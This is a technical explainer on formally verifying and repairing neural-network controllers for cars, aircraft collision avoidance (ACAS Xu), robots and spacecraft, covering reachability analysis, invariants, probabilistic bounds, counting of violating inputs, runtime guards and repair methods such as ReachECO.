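|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds an altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
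| Robot avoids an obstacle, training on sets | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |

The two robot controllers have the same architecture, but the second was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which made CORA's proof about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second.

The starting set matters when comparing such results. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property after shrinking the starting ranges to a hundredth of their size. CORA's results table lists a pole-balancing benchmark as verified, but the proof covers starting ranges only 40% as wide as specified.

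immrax solves a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously. For one pendulum controller it found a violation, while the other three tools proved the same property with an update every 0.05 seconds. Both answers can be right. A proof for one update rate does not cover another.

### Branch and bound over several steps

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) applies the branch-and-bound methods of network verifiers to the whole loop. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, combines one copy of the network per time step with the equations of motion into a single large function from the starting state to the final one. It can then calculate linear bounds across many steps without replacing the set of possible states with a box after each one.

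If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a network node or the range of a state variable at any step. A split halfway through the trajectory helps when the set is small at the start and becomes hard to handle later. In two tests with the same number of pieces, allowing such splits made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

The researchers compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH benchmarks, simplified to discrete time steps. CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. In four of the 12 problems the property is false, and these counted as solved if the tool computed the reachable sets. In the other eight, CLIPPER proved six properties and CORA five. No tool solved the docking or quadrotor problems, although CORA had proved the quadrotor property in continuous time.

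CLIPPER was over 100 times faster than CORA on the car that keeps a safe distance, but slower on three problems that involve steering. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER reports each reachable set as a box, which causes wrapping errors when the set turns.

### Backward reachability

Backward reachability starts from the collision and works back to the states that could have led to it. For each command, the tool reverses one control period of motion and keeps only the earlier states in which the controller would have issued that command. It then repeats the step from the states that remain. If none remain, no trajectory leads to that collision. If the search reaches a permitted starting state, it has found a path to the collision.

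At 27 m and 34 m/s, the car is already certain to crash. If the last command was *accelerate*, the car was at 60 m and 32 m/s one second earlier. The controller does accelerate there, so the search keeps this state. If the last command was *brake*, the car was at 63.5 m and 39 m/s one second earlier. The controller never brakes at that distance, so the search drops this state.

A forward search has to cover every possible start, including the many that never come near a collision. A backward search skips those, which saves a lot of work when the starting set is huge and collisions are rare.

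### Collisions in the original ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran used a backward search to try to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions over their entire operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. These conditions are more favourable than real encounters, so a collision under them is a serious fault, and a proof of safety would have been only a first step.

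A near mid-air collision normally means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In this study, it means that they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when no time remains until they lose vertical separation. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

The method depends on **state quantization**, which rounds the relative position, the ownship's heading and both speeds to fixed steps before the network runs. Jia and Rinard used a similar quantization for single commands, but they rounded the network's inputs instead of the state of the encounter. With position and velocity as variables, one second of flight under a fixed advisory is a linear calculation that a computer can reverse exactly.

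The search has four steps:

1. Divide all the collision states into pieces. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200.
2. For each piece, reverse one second of flight under the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in the result, and keep those in which a network issues that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain or one of them lies outside the 60,760-foot range.

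If the search finds a path from a permitted start to a collision, the researchers replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They proved that this process eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. A proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original.

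The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the original system. The paper describes four in detail:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Length of encounter | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder was in range, but was too slow to get clear |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | The ownship was already clear and turned back into the intruder's path |
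| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | The ownship kept turning right in the final seconds |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second encounter is the most worrying. The intruder approached from behind, and I calculate from the recorded positions that it would have passed about 4,300 feet away if the ownship had continued straight.

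The distances in the trace support this. The aircraft came within 254 feet of each other only because the network ordered a weak right turn when the intruder was still 54,540 feet away, and the collision followed 54 seconds later. Bak and Tran point out that a common measure of such systems, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, can hide collisions that the system causes.

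The third collision barely counts as one, because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart and the limit is 500. In the fourth, the switch from left to right came when the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −π to π. The researchers think this jump in the network's input probably caused the collision.

Random simulation almost never produced a collision while the vertical separation was shrinking. With both aircraft at the same altitude, it produced about 17 collisions in each batch of 1.5 million encounters. In these collisions, the intruder never flew slower than 927 feet per second and the ownship never flew faster than 452. The backward search found same-altitude collisions with an intruder at 390 feet per second and with an ownship at 882. Someone who relied on the simulations might again have been misled, this time into concluding that only very slow aircraft were at risk from very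 fast ones.

Bak and Tran then looked for a range of speeds that they could prove safe. They proved that the rounded system has no collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with rounding steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and further refinement led to the collision at 964 feet per second.

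Besides the rounding, this proof has an important gap because the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot collision circle in less than half a second. The researchers note that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks. The gap does not affect the collisions they found.

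The backward search was much faster than an earlier forward analysis by Julian and Kochenderfer, which took 227 processor hours on the smaller HorizontalCAS networks with both speeds fixed. With the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute on their server. But the forward method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, while the backward search assumed there were none.

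### Invariants and control envelopes

A forward search covers only as many steps as the tool computes, but an invariant can prove safety for an unlimited time. An invariant is a set of states that contains every permitted starting state and no collision states, and that the system never leaves. To prove the last condition, engineers only need to show that one step from any state in the set ends in the set, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

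For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², a suitable invariant is the set of states in which it can still stop:

d > w²/10

where d is the distance in metres and w the speed in metres per second. Braking always keeps the car in this set. Accelerating for one second does so only if

d − (w + 1) > (w + 2)²/10

The rule allows *accelerate* at 120 m and 28 m/s, where the left side is 91 and the right side is 90, but not at 91 m and 30 m/s, where the two sides are 60 and 102.4. It identifies the fatal command two seconds before the original danger-zone rule applies. Because it is an open-loop property, a verifier that can handle squared speeds can check it without following the car over time.

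Prebet and colleagues proved a control envelope of this kind for their highway car. A car that starts in the invariant and stays within the envelope never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The proof allows the reaction time to vary up to a fixed limit and the braking force to vary between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum. It also allows the car in front to change its acceleration at any time, but it covers only straight driving in a single lane.

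The team needed two more proofs to connect the envelope to the network. The envelope restricts the car's acceleration, but the network outputs three scores, so the team proved that any command chosen from permitted scores keeps the car's motion within the envelope. The original invariant included accelerations and clock times that the network does not receive. The team replaced it with a formula over positions and speeds and proved that the two are equivalent under stated assumptions about the surrounding software.

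Neither of the two trained networks passed the final check, so neither has the unlimited-time guarantee. The check took 3.6 hours for the first network and 1.9 hours for the second. A failed check does not mean that a crash will follow, because the controller may recover at the next step.

For many systems, no suitable invariant is known and engineers have to search for one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes how a verifier can check a candidate Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the target. For the cruise controller, V = (w − 10)² works because each step halves the error, which reduces V to a quarter. Speeds that start between 8 and 12 m/s therefore always stay in that range, which plain intervals could not show for even one step.

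In harder cases, V can itself be a neural network. The verifier treats V, the controller and the equations of motion as one function and tries to prove over a whole region that

V(next state) − V(current state) < ε

where ε is a small tolerance, needed because V cannot fall any further at the target itself. Barrier functions use similar inequalities to prove that a system never enters a forbidden region. If the proof fails, the controller may still be safe, because a different function might work.

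### Probabilities instead of worst cases

If the pilot and the intruder can accelerate in many ways, there is often some unlikely combination of accelerations that leads to a collision. Reachability analysis then shows that a collision is possible, whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculated an upper limit on that probability for a set of VerticalCAS networks.

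The model of the aircraft is random. Each second, the intruder accelerates up or down at an eighth of gravity or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability. The ownship responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one to represent a short delay. After a climb or descent advisory, it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

The method divides all possible states into cells and uses the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could issue in each cell. Cells that contain a collision get a probability of 1. For every other cell c, the limit is

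P(c) = max over possible advisories of Σᵢ pᵢ · Pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random response and Pᵢ is the highest limit among the cells that this response could lead to. Suppose an advisory has three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the highest limits in the cells they lead to are 0.01, 0 and 0.10. The result is 0.005 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.025. If the network could also issue another advisory somewhere in the cell, with a result of 0.04, the whole cell gets 0.04.

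Large cells make this calculation useless, because it always assumes the worst advisory and the worst next cell. In a simplified version with a fixed intruder speed, 340,000 cells gave a limit of 1.0, which is no guarantee. Splitting the cells near possible collisions reduced the limit to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells and to 0.0268 with 12 million.

For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It guarantees that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from any state with 40 seconds left until the loss of horizontal separation, and below 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight. A probability of 0.06 would be unacceptable in practice, but these are upper limits for the worst starting states under a pessimistic model of the pilot. Random simulations from a range of states gave lower probabilities, and Katz and colleagues expect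 that more computing time would lower the limits further.

The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the intruder's acceleration in one second does not affect its acceleration in the next. Under this model, an intruder has only about a 1 in 59,000 chance of accelerating downwards for ten seconds in a row, but a real pilot who starts a descent might do so.

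## What to do when the check finds a violation

Before changing the controller, engineers should replay the counterexample on the deployed version and find out whether the machine can ever reach that state. If it can't, they correct the definition of the danger zone, for example by adding a condition that links two inputs, and write down the physical reason the state is unreachable. Without a written reason, they may be tempted to exclude inconvenient counterexamples one by one until the check passes.

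A simulated crash can also be partly caused by the simulator. In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues counted 221 crashes that even full braking did not prevent, because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. With finer steps, full braking prevented these crashes, but the car still crashed in almost all cases when the network controlled it.

If the violation is real, it helps to know where in the zone it occurs and how much of the zone it covers. A fault in a few small patches can be repaired locally, while a network that fails in half the zone probably needs retraining.

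### Counting the violating inputs

A verifier answers "violated" whether a network fails in one tiny spot or almost everywhere. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, describe a way to measure the violating share with any complete verifier:

1. Ask whether the box contains an input that breaks the rule. If not, the whole box is safe.
2. Otherwise, ask whether it contains an input that keeps the rule. If not, the whole box is in violation.
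3. If it contains both, cut it in half and start again with each half.

In one example, two inputs each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 10,201 combinations. The method finds that 8,951 of them (87.7%) break the rule.

With continuous inputs, the splitting has to stop at some smallest box. Controller A's faulty strip runs diagonally, so some boxes always contain both safe and violating inputs. If the smallest boxes measure 31 cm by 0.16 m/s, 144 of the 4,096 boxes are mixed and the rest are safe, so at most 3.5% of the zone is in violation. Halving both sides of the boxes puts the share between 0.6% and 2.9%, and the true figure is 1.5%.

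Finding one violation is NP-complete, but counting them all is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT problem can be turned into a network in which each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input. Finding one solution shows that the problem can be solved, but not how many other solutions it has.

The same paper describes an estimate called CountingProVe that takes less computation. It repeatedly splits the box and keeps one part at random, until what remains is small enough for an exact count. After s splits, it multiplies the count by 2ˢ. The result is correct on average but can be far too high or too low in a single run, so the method divides it by a safety factor and takes the lowest of several runs. With a factor of 2 and ten runs, the chance that the final estimate exceeds the true count is at most one in 1,024.

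### ε-ProVe

To repair a controller, engineers also need to know where the violations are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, replaced the verifier in the splitting method with random samples. Their tool, ε-ProVe, runs the network on n random points in a box. It marks the box as safe if every point keeps the rule and unsafe if every point breaks it. Otherwise it splits the box and tests the parts, stopping at a minimum size. Boxes that are still mixed at that size don't count as safe.

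If all n points in a box keep the rule, then at least a share R of the box is safe with confidence α, where

1 − Rⁿ = α

This is the same calculation as for clean test samples, with R as one minus the violation rate. For R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%, one box needs 1,379 points. With m boxes, each has some chance of being wrong, so every box needs more points:

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

For 10,000 boxes, this gives about 3,200 points per box. The researchers used 3,500.

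| Network | Inputs | Share of zone marked safe | Time | Share found by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact count, 234 minutes) |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% | 61 s | 67.59% (a million random points) |
| ACAS Xu N₂,₁, Property 2 | 5 | 97.47% | 27 s | 99.25% (a million random points) |
| ACAS Xu N₃,₃, Property 2 | 5 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (a million random points) |

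The guaranteed share is slightly lower than the share marked safe, because up to 0.5% of each safe box may be in violation. For N₂,₁ it is 99.5% of 97.47%, or about 97.0%. The million random points took 0.6 seconds and gave a more accurate figure, so they are the better choice for someone who only wants the share. But ε-ProVe also returns the boxes, 2,462 in this case.

Boxes marked safe can contain violations. If violations cover 0.1% of a box, 3,500 sampled points will all miss them about 3% of the time. The researchers ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes marked safe for one small network and found violations in two. The violations covered 0.03% of one box and 0.05% of the other, both well below the permitted 0.5%.

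The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad a missed violation can be, as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out. The guarantee concerns the share of the zone's volume, not how often the machine enters the faulty part. If engineers know how likely each input is, they can use the method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which finds safe and unsafe regions and adds up their probabilities to get a guaranteed range for the chance of a safe output.

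### Retraining on counterexamples

The obvious remedy is to add the counterexamples to the training data with the correct command. This needs no new software on the machine, and the network may also learn to handle similar states that are not in the data. *SpecRepair* (2021) automates this process. It searches for counterexamples, retrains the network on the original data with a penalty for each violation, and repeats these steps if the search or a final verifier run finds another counterexample.

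Nobody knows whether such a repair loop always ends for neural networks. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, proved that it always ends for some simpler models but may not end in a more general setting.

Retraining can also introduce new errors, because each weight affects the output for many inputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested this on the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉, which violates Property 8. Ordinary retraining corrected 5,250 of 5,466 counterexamples that had not been used for retraining, but it caused errors on 650 of 5,466 other points that the network had previously gotten right. On the points used for retraining, the number of errors rose from 3 to 181. Retraining that adjusted one layer and stopped early caused errors on less than 1% of the previously correct points, so the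 damage depends heavily on the settings.

A retrained network has to go through every check again, including those for rules the original never broke. Old counterexamples are useful only as a quick first test. For the highway car, training a second network with more emergency braking reduced the number of violating regions only from 14,917 to 11,059.

### Repairing chosen outputs

Local repair changes as little of the controller as possible. *Provable Repair* does this by adjusting the weights of a single layer. If that is the last layer, the scores are linear in its weights, so requiring the controller to choose a particular command for a given input is a linear condition. An optimiser then finds the smallest change that meets all the conditions, or proves that no change to that layer can meet them.

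On N₂,₉, this repair took 21 seconds, and all 5,466 points that had been correct stayed correct. It also corrected 5,176 of the 5,466 unseen counterexamples, slightly fewer than retraining did. The proof covers every point on ten flat slices through the five-dimensional danger zone. A verifier still has to check the rest of the zone.

Controller A needs only a small change of this kind. *Accelerate* scores k·t, and t is never more than 0.06, so lowering k from 20 to 16 makes *brake* win everywhere, though the lowest margin is only 0.04. The smallest possible change tends to leave the margin close to zero, so it is sensible to require a larger one. Setting k = 10 gives controller B, whose lowest margin is 0.4.

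### Runtime guards

A runtime guard checks each command before the machine carries it out, without changing the network. It works with any network, including one too large to verify, and engineers can install it while they repair the network. Guards differ in what they do with a forbidden command. A monitor with a fallback replaces it with a fixed safe action, a shield picks the network's next-best permitted command, and a safety filter changes the command just enough to make it safe.

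For controller A, the guard could be one line of code that replaces *accelerate* with *brake* whenever the measurements lie in the danger zone. The table compares it with two repairs:

| Remedy | What engineers change | Where the command changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of the weights | k, from 20 to 16 | In the strip, and where the strip continues outside the zone |
| Repair of single cells, with inputs rounded to 1 m and 0.5 m/s | The command for 16 of the 441 possible inputs | Only in those 16 cells |
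| Guard | Nothing in the network | Only in the strip |

At 34 m and 5.5 m/s, for example, the repair of the weights turns *accelerate* into *brake*, although no rule forbade accelerating there.

The guard needs its own proof, because making the car obey the rule may not make it safe. Suppose this car also brakes at 5 m/s². If the guard first acts at 10 m, when the car is moving at 15 m/s, it acts too late, because the car needs 22.5 m to stop. Engineers have to prove that the fallback is safe from every state where the guard might take over, and that the guard always takes over in time.

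Prebet and colleagues had such a proof for their highway car. If the network's command fails the test in the control envelope, the car brakes, which keeps it from hitting the car in front for as long as the assumptions hold. They tried two guards based on this test on the first network, in runs where the car in front braked hard:

| Controller | Crashes in 1,000 runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
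| Network alone | 996 | 5.44 |
| Monitor that falls back to braking | 0 | 16.47 |
| Shield that picks the best permitted command | 0 | 16.47 |

The two guards had equal rewards, the simulator's score for good driving, but they behaved differently. The shield kept the car's speed constant in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitor never did.

The study also shows how a guard can fail. The shield was designed to act only when the surroundings match the model in the proof. The simulator sometimes produced speeds slightly outside the model's range, which would have switched the shield off. The researchers had to widen the range, so the shield they tested differed slightly from the original. They also used a Python version of the monitor, without the verified code generation its design provides for.

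Without a simple model of safe behaviour, engineers can start from a map of the network's faults. In their 2025 study of robots and water drones, Marzari and colleagues used ε-ProVe to list the regions where a navigation network behaved unsafely. They built a safety filter that adjusts the robot's speed and turning only as much as needed to keep it away from those regions and from obstacles. On a physical robot, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero, and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%. These are averages over only ten trajectories, and the map comes from sampling, so the evidence is much weaker than a proof.

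A guard can also hand control to a second controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this for an inverted pendulum and a rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A monitor switches to a simple backup controller when the state becomes dangerous or the network's output arrives too late. The backup can recover only from certain states, so the monitor must switch before the machine leaves them. For the pendulum, the team used a Lyapunov function to calculate a set of recoverable states. This set is smaller than the true one, so the monitor switches too early rather than too late. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth can make a system unstable. One remedy is to return control to the network only once the state is well inside the safe set.

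Guards suit temporary hazards, but intervening at the same obstacle on every trip adds up to a considerable burden. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead repair the controller once when a permanent obstacle appears. They start from a barrier function that proved the old system safe, and first try to adjust only this proof near the obstacle. If that fails, they change the controller there as well. They also check every transition into and out of the repaired region, because crossing between two safe regions can still be unsafe. The method succeeded on all four test systems with five new obstacles, usually within tens of seconds, while retraining from scratch mostly failed. The repaired controllers' reward was 16.2% lower on average.

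### ReachECO

If the mistake comes several seconds before the collision, changing the last command doesn't help. ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a failed reachability analysis to find the commands that have to change.

It works on controllers with one fixed command per policy cell, such as the Differentiable Weightless Controllers mentioned earlier. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) tested a version in which 63 thresholds per measurement define the cells, and the number of "yes" results from the last layer of lookup tables determines the command. These controllers did clearly worse than ordinary networks on only one of five simulated robots, a running robot called HalfCheetah, where they scored 7,500 and the ordinary networks scored 11,500.

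ReachECO repairs such a controller in five steps:

1. Compute the reachable sets forward until one of them touches a collision or a state from which a collision is already known to be unavoidable.
2. Look for other commands in that cell that lead to a safe continuation.
3. If there are none, go back one time step and look for a continuation that stays safe for one step longer.
4. Choose one command per cell so that all the continuations found so far work together, staying close to the original commands.
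5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The car from the previous section accelerates at every distance above 30 m. At 60 m and 32 m/s, braking only delays the crash, so the search eventually gets back to 91 m and 30 m/s, where the car can still stop with 1 m to spare. Changing that command alone isn't enough, because one second later the car is at 63.5 m and 25 m/s, and a second after that at 41 m and 20 m/s, and the original controller would accelerate at both points. All three cells have to change to *brake*, and each must be small enough that braking works from every state in it.

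The finished repair is a small extra circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the command. In every other cell, the output is bit-for-bit unchanged.

Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the number of steps analysed, or forever if the reachable sets stop growing. They also proved that ReachECO always ends, either with a repair or with "unknown". If a repair exists that the reachability analysis can confirm, ReachECO finds it, as long as the search includes the necessary commands and the solver doesn't run out of time. These guarantees all depend on the model of how the machine moves.

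| Task | Controllers repaired or certified | Cells changed | Time per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 5 | 12.6% on average | 19 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 5, none and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

For **cruise control**, the proof covers unlimited time, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In these runs, ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision and could only change commands to full braking. When the researchers also supplied the exact boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed the commands in 8.2% of cells. Repeated verification and retraining with the same information also produced safe controllers, but took 25 seconds and changed the commands in 97% of cells.

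The docking proof covers a larger starting region than the competition benchmark on which CORA and JuliaReach had failed, and it continues until the spacecraft has docked. However, the controllers differ from the benchmark's, and their fixed command for each cell makes the analysis easier. One of the three controllers was unsafe in about a quarter of simulated runs before the repair, but the repair changed only 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

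The car had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the 39 changed cells. Either the simulations missed a rare danger, or the computed sets were too large and the original controller was already safe in those cells. In either case, changing the cells made the proof possible.

All three systems have few state variables. The search takes a lot of computation when a mistake comes many steps before the collision, and Kresse and colleagues regard scaling it to systems with more variables as the main remaining challenge.
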